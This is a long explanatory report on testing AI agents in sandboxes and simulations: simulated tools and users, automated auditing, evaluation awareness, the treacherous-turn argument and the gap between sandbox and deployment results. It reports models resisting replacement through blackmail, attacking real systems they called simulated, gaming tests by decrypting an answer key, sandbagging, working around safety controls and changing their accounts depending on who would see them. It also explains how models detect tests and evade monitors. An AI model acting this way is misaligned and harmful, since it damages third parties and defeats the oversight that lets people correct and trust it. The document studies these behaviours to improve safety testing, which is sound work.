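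Scripted tools can also fail silently. In Voroshilov's first version, the contact search ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that tried to filter the list received the whole database and could have emailed everyone on it by accident. A broader search had the opposite problem. It always returned the fifty most eligible contacts first, so the agent could not reach the people it was forbidden to email. Voroshilov found this fault only by looking for ways the sandbox might be stopping the agent from breaking the rules. Voroshilov discarded 51 pilot runs because of such errors.

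The warranty company can reduce these errors by keeping the hidden state in an ordinary database and using the model only to word the replies. Before the first run, it should also have an employee deliberately commit each violation to test the scoring program. If the program misses the employee's lie about a guarantee, a clean result from the agent doesn't show that the agent was honest about guarantees.

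### ToolEmu and the realism of simulated failures

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early system for testing agents with tools simulated by a language model. It used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools in 144 test cases. According to Li and colleagues, a case took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a sandbox with real tools. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases.

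Human reviewers then judged that 68.8% of the failures would be real risks outside the simulation. Li and colleagues call the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but it is the share of reported failures that were false alarms. It doesn't measure the share of safe runs that the system marked as failures or the share of real failures that it missed.

A false alarm rate of about three in ten is acceptable for finding problems, because a person can read each reported failure and discard the false ones, but it is much less acceptable for measuring how often an agent misbehaves. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a simulator built on a current one might produce fewer false alarms, but testers would need to repeat the human check to know.

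### Simulated users

ToolEmu's agents received a single instruction and then worked alone. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) added a simulated user who could answer questions, change the subject or push the agent to do harm. In one scenario, smoke appears in a smart home and the user tries to convince the agent that there is no fire.

GPT-4o played the user, simulated the tools and scored the result, but it received different information in each role. Only the judge had the checklist of safe and harmful outcomes. The agent did not see the user's goal, and the simulated user did not see the agent's tools or their outputs. Otherwise, a simulated customer could read the guarantee record and catch a lie that most real customers would believe.

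Zhou and colleagues ran 132 scenarios with five user profiles each and found safety risks in 62% of the simulations. Human reviewers checked 100 conversations and found the simulated users believable in 92% and the tool replies free of critical errors in 94%. If the two kinds of fault were unrelated, about 86% of conversations would be free of both. The overall trends were similar when the tests were repeated with another model as the user and judge.

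Reviewers can judge whether a simulated customer is believable without knowing whether the simulated customers as a group are as trusting, confused or impatient as the warranty company's real ones. Zhou and colleagues found that well-meaning users sometimes helped agents avoid harm by supplying missing information. If the simulated customers mention how long their guarantees last more often than real customers do, the company's agent will have fewer chances to lie in testing than in real use.

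Simulated users are more dependable when they only have to answer questions from known facts. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a manual check in which only 4 of 312 replies from such a user were wrong. The agent's score on one measure of task success still depended somewhat on which model played the user. It was 39.2 with GPT-4.1 and 44.5 with GPT-5, so testers should record which model played the user.

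Voroshilov used a fully scripted manager instead, with six prepared complaints and five stock answers to the agent's questions. Every run applied the same pressure, which made the effect of the agent's instructions easier to isolate. But a scripted manager can't respond to an argument or notice that the agent has misunderstood, so it is better for comparing instructions than for discovering new kinds of misconduct.

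### Automated auditing with Petri

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, gives one model, the auditor, control of almost the whole simulation. A tester writes a short scenario description, called a seed. The auditor then writes the tested model's instructions, plays the users and invents the tool replies. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that the auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point, and that a judge model scores the transcripts.

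An auditor that adapts can find problems that a fixed script would miss. However, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary choice of seeds. The warranty company could use Petri to discover, for example, that its agent lies to customers who mention a recent bereavement, then measure how often this happens with a representative set of customers.

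The January 2026 version included two changes meant to make the simulations more realistic. A second model checked each of the auditor's actions before the tested model saw it, and sent implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds to add background details and make temptations less obvious. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs that a model recognised the test by a median of 47.3%.

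The more realistic scenarios led some models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggested that the models had missed the temptation among the ordinary material. A tester could mistake this for better behaviour. The log in the warranty company's privacy test would help distinguish the two, because it shows whether the agent ever opened the folder of complaints.

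In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism more directly. They showed a judge model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The audit's realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit transcript. A perfect imitation would be picked about half the time.

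In coding tests, Petri's audits won only 4.6% of comparisons. When Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and program code, the win rate rose to 32.8%. The judge flagged overly tidy surroundings less often but inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more trouble keeping track of a large real program. The tested model cheated at about the same rate as before.

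Real materials helped much less in a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real materials then raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake genuine conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. A low win rate in tests of serious misconduct may therefore partly reflect how unusual the situation is, which better tools can't change.

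Later versions of Petri replace more of the simulation with real software. Anthropic describes an add-on called Dish that can run a model with the same instructions and surrounding software it has in deployment. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes another extension, which simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders can see its results as neutral.

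*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) introduced critique refinement, in which the auditor drafts an action, the tested model criticises its realism, and the auditor tries again. The tested model also chooses between drafts. The method roughly tripled the realism win rate for three of the four models tested, though the rate stayed below half. Under the more realistic tests, two Claude models behaved slightly worse and GPT-5.5 slightly better, so greater realism doesn't always uncover more misconduct. The method also relies on the tested model to give honest advice about its own test, and a model could give dishonest advice to keep tests recognisable.

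### Robots and vehicles

A robot in a faulty test can crush someone's hand, so developers usually start in a simulator and move towards the real world in stages. Singh and colleagues describe how each stage tests something the previous one assumed. In a pure simulation, both the robot and its surroundings are software. Developers then connect the deployed control software to the simulator, and then add real hardware, such as a controller or gripper. In a supervised trial, the complete machine works in real conditions while people stand ready to stop it.

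A simulator can get physical contact wrong. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object, because the simulator treated the gripper as ideal and did not model how its parts give under pressure. Even perfect simulated images would not show the force on the object, so developers have to measure it on a real gripper.

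Timing errors are just as easy to miss. A simulator may pause its clock while the controller computes its next command, but a real robot arm keeps moving. At half a metre per second, an arm that receives its stop command a tenth of a second late travels an extra five centimetres before it begins to slow down. Connecting the real controller to a simulator that runs in real time can expose the delay, but it can't show whether the simulated arm slows down as the real one would.

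Connecting hardware also makes containment harder. A faulty command that only changed a number in the simulation can move a motor on real hardware. Singh and colleagues recommend an emergency stop that works independently of the learned controller, since a software stop could get stuck behind the same blocked messages as the faulty command. Testers must record operators' interventions in supervised trials, because a run that ended safely only because someone pressed the stop button is not a success for the robot.

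Some developers now use learned world models, which generate a robot's surroundings from training data instead of calculating them from physical equations. These have the same weakness as model-simulated tools, because an image can look right while the physics behind it is wrong. The developers of one such system, Cosmos, reported physical inaccuracies in scenes with a lot of contact. A world model could help test whether a robot recognises a cup in poor light, but not how hard the robot can safely squeeze it.

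### Raising an AI inside a simulated world

All of these simulations test systems that have already learned a great deal about the real world. A more radical proposal is to create an AI inside a simulated world, let it develop there, and release it only if it behaves well.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers analysed what might follow if machines became more intelligent than people. He described a "leakproof" singularity, in which such machines develop in a virtual world that nothing can leave. People could run many of these worlds, find out which ways of creating an AI repeatedly turn out well, and then let the resulting systems out.

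Chalmers argued that a perfectly leakproof simulated world is impossible, or at least pointless. People have to observe the AI to learn anything from it, and whatever they observe can influence them. He concluded that designers must also keep information from leaking in, because an AI that understood human psychology could manipulate the people watching it.

Jacob Cannell developed a more detailed plan in *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022). A simbox is a simulated world, much like a video game, whose inhabitants are AI agents that learn from experience. The world might resemble the Middle Ages or a fantasy story, so that its inhabitants never encounter computers and have little reason to think they live in a simulation. Developers would compare how well agents of different designs treat others, then improve the most altruistic designs and test them again.

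The plan has an advantage over every test described so far, because an agent that has never heard of AI testing can't fake good behaviour for the testers. But this advantage depends on three premises, each open to serious objections.

**No information leaks in.** Today's leading models fail this condition before the test begins because they learn from human writing about computers, psychology and AI safety. To meet it, developers would have to train a new system without that material and give up much of what makes current models useful. They could test a design in the simbox and train the same design on human knowledge afterwards, but the tested system's good behaviour might depend on how it was trained, and the released system would have been trained differently.

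A simulated world can reveal information about its makers even if it contains no human writing. Chalmers pointed out that an AI could draw conclusions about its designers from how they built its surroundings, and advised them to avoid arbitrary choices where possible. A medieval village with recognisably human families, laws and jokes contains thousands of such choices. Removing them would give the AI less information about its designers, but would also make the village less useful for learning how an agent would treat people.

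An AI might suspect that its world is simulated even if that world contains no computers, since people suspected that the world was a dream or a deception long before computers existed. A simulator also has to save computing power, so a careful investigator might notice that distant objects lack detail or that matter behaves oddly at small scales. Developers could end each run before its inhabitants invented good instruments, but they would then learn little about the more capable systems that worry them most.

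An agent's vague suspicion that it has a hidden creator may be less of a problem for testing than it seems, because the agent still doesn't know what the creator wants and so can't easily fake the right behaviour. But it could guess, as followers of many religions have, that the creator rewards kindness. It might then treat its neighbours well to earn a reward, and its conduct would be a poor guide to what it would do once it stopped expecting one.

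An AI's conduct in a simulated world reveals its values. An agent might share its food because it cares about its neighbours, or because they would punish it for refusing. Developers could separate these motives by making some agents rich, powerful and safe from punishment. They could also introduce strangers unlike any the agent has met, to see whether it cares about them as well as those it grew up with. Such tests would make the evidence much stronger, though an agent may behave differently with power over a village than with power over computer networks and factories.

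Release is the hardest case, because the agent would discover that its whole life had been a test and its neighbours part of the experiment. It might feel grateful, or conclude that it owed its makers nothing. Developers could rehearse this by releasing the agent into a second simulation and watching its reaction. But once it learned of that deception, it would have reason to doubt every later release, including the real one.

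Raising agents in this way may also wrong the agents. If they can suffer, then running thousands of worlds with famine and war, and deleting the inhabitants who turn out badly, would cause the kind of harm that a sandbox is supposed to prevent. Milder worlds would reduce this harm but also give the agents fewer temptations to resist.

Chalmers thought that a virtual world would almost certainly fail to contain a superintelligence, but that it might still help people observe and influence less capable systems at an earlier stage. For that purpose, the agent only needs to remain unaware of the simulation long enough to show how it behaves, though developers would still need a way to tell when it had found out.

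## Systems that suspect they are being tested

Unlike the agents in Cannell's plan, today's models are trained on a great deal of text about AI testing, and many can tell a test from ordinary use better than chance. Evaluation awareness is a system's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested, and it can undermine both elicitation and transfer.

### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

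Suppose the warranty agent notices that every customer's email address uses a domain reserved for testing. The company chose those addresses to protect real people, so a containment measure has given the test away. Four different things might follow:

- **Detection:** the agent can tell that the conversation is a test.
- **Saying so:** the agent writes in its reasoning that this looks like a test.
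- **Changed behaviour:** the agent tells the customer the truth about her guarantee because it suspects a test, and would otherwise have lied.
- **Sandbagging:** the agent deliberately underperforms to look less capable. A model that can find flaws in software might report that it found none.

A model can detect a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's figures for two Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified the test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified it 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Awareness had probably risen, but testers who counted only the remarks would have concluded that it had dropped.

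A model that detects a test does not always change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study of 25 models, in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they inferred that they were being observed.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can raise its score as well as lower it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an example from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. On 2 of the 1,266 problems, after an honest search had failed, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It tried to do the same 16 more times. A tester who missed this would have credited the model with research skill it had not shown.

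### Mistaking a test for reality, and reality for a test

| | The model thinks it is a test | The model thinks it is real |
|---|---|---|
| **It is a test** | The model's conduct may be peculiar to tests | Testers see something closer to its ordinary conduct |
| **It is real** | The model may harm people it takes for props | The model acts on a correct view of its situation |

Testers usually want the model to mistake the test for reality. If the warranty agent believes a simulated customer is real, nobody loses anything and the result is more informative. The opposite mistake caused harm in 2026, when models broke into real systems that they kept describing as simulated.

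How much each mistake matters depends on how suspicion affects the model's behaviour. Some models may behave better when they suspect a test, because they expect someone to judge them. Their test results will look too good, but wrongly suspecting a test in real use does no damage. Others may behave worse, because they think nothing in a simulation has consequences. Their test results may look too bad, and wrongly suspecting a test in real use is dangerous.

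False suspicions could be very common, because real conversations far outnumber tests. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, and a model recognised 80% of tests but also suspected 10% of real conversations, then in a million conversations it would correctly suspect 800 tests and wrongly suspect 99,900 real ones. More than 99% of its suspicions would be wrong. If it relaxed its standards whenever it suspected a test, it would nearly always be relaxing them with real people.

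### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify them. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

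Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *EvalDetectBench*, using 746 transcripts and 20 ways of asking the question, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. For each of 12 models, they chose the combination of up to five questions that best drew out its ability. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the commercial models, the newest release in each family scored highest.

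These scores partly depend on how testers collect the transcripts and word the questions. Every judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. If most of the real conversations in a study come from one developer's models, the judges may be recognising a writing style. A fixed set of questions can also understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. On two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never classed the transcripts as tests when asked about the purpose of the interaction, but nearly always did when asked where the interaction came from.

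Asking directly also leads the model to consider the possibility of a test. AUROC reduces this problem because a question that raises suspicion equally for every transcript doesn't change their ranking. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

### What a sandbox gives away

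Those models all judged finished transcripts. In its OpenClaw experiment, AISI examined what an agent could find out from inside a sandbox. At first, the testers blocked outside network access, except for internal relays to language models.

The agent inferred the institute's name, and it inferred an employee's full name from a username left in the settings. It also identified the cloud provider and worked out part of the internal architecture. One request returned the names of more than a thousand specially trained models, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate history of the institute's research. The testers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information.

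This was a capability test, since the agent was told to investigate, so it doesn't show how often an agent with an ordinary task would do so. But such an agent may come across the same clues, including a username that takes no skill to read, while looking for a file it needs.

AISI warned that removing details from a test environment can also reveal the test. A real office computer has old downloads, half-finished documents and other people's names on it. Testers can replace the institute's name with a fictional company's, but merely deleting it makes the machine look unused. The false details must also be consistent with each other, which gets harder as testers add more.

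### Does suspicion change conduct?

The best-known evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), in which models controlled a fictional company's email. From the messages, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It could try to prevent the replacement by threatening to reveal the affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 was told to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test.

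The model's stated belief predicted blackmail in this scenario, but the researchers did not control what it believed in each run, so the gap does not show how much of the difference the belief caused. The belief may have changed the model's conduct. But the model may also have been more likely to describe the threat as real when it was already leaning towards blackmail, or more careful reasoning may have led it both to suspect a test and to refrain from blackmail.

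The scenario was also unusual. Willison highlights the researchers' admission that they placed many important details right next to each other, as a story would. Fortune (2025) quotes them as saying they forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm". The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models blackmail people in ordinary offices.

Developers can test causation more directly because they can access the model's internals. They find a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes test-like text from ordinary text, then suppress that pattern while the model works. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic had chosen patterns that became stronger during alignment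 training, including one for fake or suspicious content. Some of the model's apparent improvement over its predecessor may therefore have come from recognising tests.

Later models gave milder results. Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted by Ivanov, that suppressing one pattern in Claude Opus 4.6 moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing random patterns had much less effect, so general damage to the model does not explain the change. The digest *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Mythos Preview became more cooperative with people trying to misuse it, with little effect on deception or the pursuit of power. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

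An intervention of this kind shows that something in the suppressed pattern affects the model's behaviour, but not that the model was behaving well to impress its testers. A pattern for "suspicious content" might also help a model detect that a user is trying to trick it, so suppressing the pattern could make the model easier to misuse even if it had never considered whether it was being tested.

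Studies outside Anthropic have found effects of different sizes. Heidari and colleagues cite one that edited open models' written reasoning and found that mentions of a test had little influence on the answers. Another found that such mentions made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. The difference may come partly from treating all suspicion as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated Qwen3-32B's reasoning about ability tests from its reasoning about safety tests. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability. A study that averaged over both kinds of reasoning could find almost no effect.

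### What Anthropic found by replaying its incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published experiments on three of the incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. Researchers restarted each model partway through its transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and recorded what it wrote and did next.

Evidence that a system was real changed what Claude Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. The researchers added this evidence to replays just before the model committed to publishing a malicious software package. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. A direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated place to upload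 it.

Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a message about which systems it could touch, but in 40% when three turns of its own work followed the message. The researchers suspect that as the model works, its recent actions come to outweigh an earlier instruction. A company that states its rules only at the start of a long task should not assume that the model will still follow them later.

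Anthropic's internal research model investigated whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company and stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when they made the company look fictional, and always did when they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real. The model's behaviour depended on whether it believed the target was real, but ordinary evidence rarely convinced it.

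The researchers also gave newer models the transcripts at the points where the original models had chosen to attack. The table shows roughly how often each model held back on the next turn.

| Transcript | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model attacks neighbouring systems | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
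| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 held back most of the time in all three cases, while Opus 5 did so in every replay of one transcript and almost none of another. These figures cover a single turn, and the newer models were continuing another model's work, so they might never have reached the same point by themselves.

Simulated replications avoid that problem by starting from the beginning. In the impossible flag exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm far more often than the newer models, and it also described its surroundings differently. In about three-quarters of its harmful runs, it treated everything as simulated. In the rest, it treated the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The newer models did severe harm only after stating that their environment was simulated.

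Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that a habit of gaming scores can lead to serious attacks. The production models' clean results are harder to interpret, because those models may have recognised the simulation.

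### Why permission stopped Opus 4.7 when reality did not

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The researchers replayed the attack, changed the evidence, and measured how often the model still acted against the company's site.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
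| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| An explicit note to the model that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

The business record made no real difference because Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, and said so 89% of the time when asked during the attack. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, apparently because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the names matched. The notices contradicted its belief that it was authorised, which proof of the company's existence did not address.

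A cue worked on Opus 4.7 only if it challenged the belief that permitted the attack. A tester who had tried only cues about whether the situation was real would have concluded that evidence could not influence the model. Similarly, if the warranty agent sends sales emails to people on the complaints list because it interprets their complaints as consent, the company has to tell it what those people agreed to. Making the customers more lifelike will not correct that belief.

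### Why a stated belief is weak evidence

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but several results make it hard to take those statements at face value. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs from its attack one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the attack, the model's reasoning had clearly described evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model was evidently able to recognise signs of real systems when it judged the outputs separately, but not while it was carrying out its task.

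Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions also depended on who it thought would see them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time by default and 27% of the time when told in the question that its answer was private. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%. When Opus 4.7 claimed that its actions were authorised and was asked who had authorised them, it conceded every time that they were not permitted.

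None of this proves that the models were lying. They may have sincerely believed that their surroundings were simulated, much as a person who badly wants to finish a job may read ambiguous remarks as permission. Anthropic's tools for reading internal activity gave only weak evidence that the models privately doubted this. In 19% of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool's output suggested that the model was representing them as real, but that tool sometimes produces false output.

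Testers can get better evidence by changing the situation and watching what the model does. A model that believes an attack would be wrong if real people were involved should check or stop when it sees strong signs of them. Whatever Mythos 5 believed about whether the internet was real, it did not treat the question as important enough to test systematically, even while it searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

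### Good conduct as a strategy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a scenario he called the treacherous turn. A capable system whose aims conflicted with its developers' would understand that good behaviour leads to release and bad behaviour to correction. It would therefore behave well while it was weak and under observation, and pursue its own aims only once nobody could stop it. Such a system would pass the same tests as a safe one, so a pass would do little to tell them apart.

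Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that developers are 90% confident that a system is safe before they test it, and that a safe system always passes. If *q* is the chance that an unsafe system passes, then

P(safe | pass) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1*q*)

The table applies this to 1,000 such systems, of which 900 are safe.

| | Unsafe systems pass 20% of the time | Unsafe systems pass 95% of the time |
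|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 900 | 900 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 20 | 95 |
| Unsafe systems caught | 80 | 5 |
| Chance that a system that passed is safe | 900/920 = 97.8% | 900/995 = 90.5% |

If a system has a 10% chance of being unsafe before a test, passing cuts that chance to about 2% when unsafe systems can't hide their faults well. If unsafe systems pass 95% of the time, the chance barely changes. A pass could even make it slightly more likely that a system is unsafe. If safe systems passed only 90% of the time because they made honest mistakes, and unsafe systems that hide their faults passed 95% of the time, a pass would raise the chance from 10% to 10.5%.

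Repeating the test helps less when a system is strategic, because its passes would not be independent. If the same clue revealed all five tests in a series, the fifth pass would add almost nothing to the first. By comparison, five independent passes would raise confidence to 92.1% when *q* is 95%, and to more than 99.99% when *q* is 20%.

The value of a pass as evidence of safety depends on *q*, and a pass is not a sign of guilt. Critics could still object that the reasoning can't be proved wrong, since misconduct shows that a system is dangerous and good conduct shows nothing. But testers can try to estimate *q* by training models to have hidden harmful aims, running the usual tests and counting how many pass. The estimate would be uncertain, because a fault that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops during training.

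### Recklessness or strategy?

Most failures seen so far look more like recklessness than strategy. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls to finish the user's task. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception.

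Mythos 5 also behaved worst while insisting that it was being tested. This is the reverse of what Bostrom's argument predicts, since a system that wanted to pass would behave best when it suspected a test.

This reply is persuasive about the incidents, but it doesn't settle the general question. The blackmail results count against it, since Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it suspected a test. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records, though apparently to satisfy a scorer and not to get released. According to the 2026 system card, Mythos 5.1 is also among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

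Clumsy failures are also the ones testers are most likely to find. The small number of known cases of strategic deception is good evidence that models rarely attempted it clumsily, but weaker evidence that none did it well. Developers therefore have good reason to work on recklessness now, but no reason to assume that today's estimate of *q* applies to a more capable model.

### Four remedies

More realism makes a test harder for a model to recognise, but adding detail is not always the best way to disguise it. In the blackmail scenarios and others like them, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. The warranty company might gain more by giving the agent an ordinary reason to open the complaints folder than by adding a thousand old emails. Testers can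 also build tests from records of real use.

When tests look exactly like real work, a model that knows this can never rule out that it is in a simulation, even after deployment. If it treats simulations as harmless, it always has an excuse for harmful actions. Better simulators can't remove this problem, because it results from the tests being realistic.

**Honest disclosure** means telling the model that it is in a test. This suits capability tests, in which the model should try its hardest, and avoids giving models reason to distrust what testers tell them. It defeats the purpose of propensity tests, because good behaviour in an announced test is little evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Even in propensity tests, testers can be honest about the limits of the task without revealing why they set it. For example, Anthropic told its research model that it could end a broken task without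 penalty if it gave a valid reason, an instruction that was useful whether or not the model suspected a test. In every replay with this instruction, the model gave up within four turns of losing its original target.

Internal measurements could reveal awareness that a model doesn't mention. Heidari and colleagues trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six open models. At its best layer, each detector separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But the detectors' scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, so the scores and the mentions were not measuring the same thing. Such detectors may also respond to the format of a typical test question.

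To check detectors of test awareness properly, testers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They tried three families of detection methods that had no information about the sign. None reliably detected this awareness, even though the model recognised tests from fairly obvious cues.

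The experiment is better evidence about exam questions than about agents. The model added the sign to nearly every answer on MMLU, a well-known exam, but to only 5% of answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. In the blackmail scenarios it almost never used the sign, even when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. Still, if a detector flags nothing, developers should not treat that as proof that the model did not suspect a test.

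Suppressing the internal pattern associated with a model's suspicion that it is being tested may be more useful than trying to read it. Developers can run the same test with and without suppression and see whether suppression makes the model behave worse. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack and the warranty company does not have.

**Training systems to act as if effects are real** would make the other three remedies less important, because a model's suspicions don't affect the result if it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic has built training tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later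 experiment, a version of the model trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

That improvement could reflect evaluation awareness, since Anthropic measured it in simulations. Heidari and colleagues cite a study in which models scored as safer, without ever mentioning a test, after training on documents that described how evaluations work. Training on staged obstacles might likewise teach a model to recognise them. Developers can reduce this risk by checking the model on kinds of obstacle that its training did not include.

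Acting as if everything is real would also be the wrong rule for some work. A model that refused to attack any system that might be real could not take a cyber test, and one that treated every character as a real person could not write a convincing villain. The Opus 4.7 replays suggest a narrower rule, under which a model does only what someone with the authority has permitted and asks when that is unclear. It can follow this rule without first deciding whether it is in a cyber exercise or a real office.

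## How far sandbox results predict behaviour in deployment

Even an agent that never suspected a test could treat real customers differently from simulated ones, because other things also change at release. The deployment gap, the rate of a behaviour in real use minus its rate in the sandbox, measures the total effect of everything that changes. A positive gap means the test made the agent look safer than it is.

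A sandbox rate and a deployment rate are comparable only if they count the same thing. Suppose the warranty agent lies to 5% of simulated customers, all of whom already have a guarantee. If only one real customer in 50 has one, the company will find lies in 0.1% of its logged conversations, even though the agent is as dishonest as before. Similarly, the difference between Claude Mythos 5's 82% rate of severe harm in Anthropic's impossible flag exercise and its 21% rate of unsanctioned action in AISI's internet test is not a deployment gap, because the tasks differed and the two teams counted different acts.

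### Five steps from the sandbox to real use

Testers can explain a gap between sandbox and deployment results by changing one thing at a time and measuring the rate after each change. The invented figures below are for lies that reach customers, per 1,000 emails to people who are already covered. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Lies per 1,000 emails | Difference |
|---|---|---|
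| None: the original sandbox test | 20 | |
| System configuration: a filter for false claims is on | 12 | −8 |
| Inputs: real customers' questions replace the testers' own | 10 | −2 |
| Environment: the records system is as slow and patchy as the real one | 11 | +1 |
| Length of task: a full week's work replaces a single conversation | 19 | +8 |
| Belief: the agent takes its customers for real people | 21 | +2 |

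The test was wrong about two important things, but the errors happened to cancel, because the filter removed eight lies per 1,000 emails and the long week added eight. The overall gap of one lie per 1,000 emails therefore makes the prediction look better than it was.

This matters as soon as the company changes anything. The filter blocked 40% of the lies in the sandbox, and if it blocks the same share in real use, removing it would raise the rate there from 21 to 35. A manager who saw only that the rate was 20 in the sandbox without the filter and 21 in real use with it might conclude that the filter does nothing and stop paying for it.

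The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes. If the testers had lengthened the task first, the rate would have risen from 20 to about 35, and the filter would then have removed about 14 lies instead of eight. The total gap would be the same. Testers who report a breakdown should therefore state the order.

The company can take the first four steps inside its sandbox, but it can't directly set what the agent believes. Experiments that suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested give a partial estimate of the last step. Otherwise, the last step is the remaining difference between the most realistic sandbox and real use, including everything the testers forgot.

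For agents, the length of the task can matter more than any other factor in the table. If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of doing serious harm at each step, it has about a 10% chance of doing so within 100 steps and 63% within 1,000. The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A one-hour test might have ended before any of the misconduct began.

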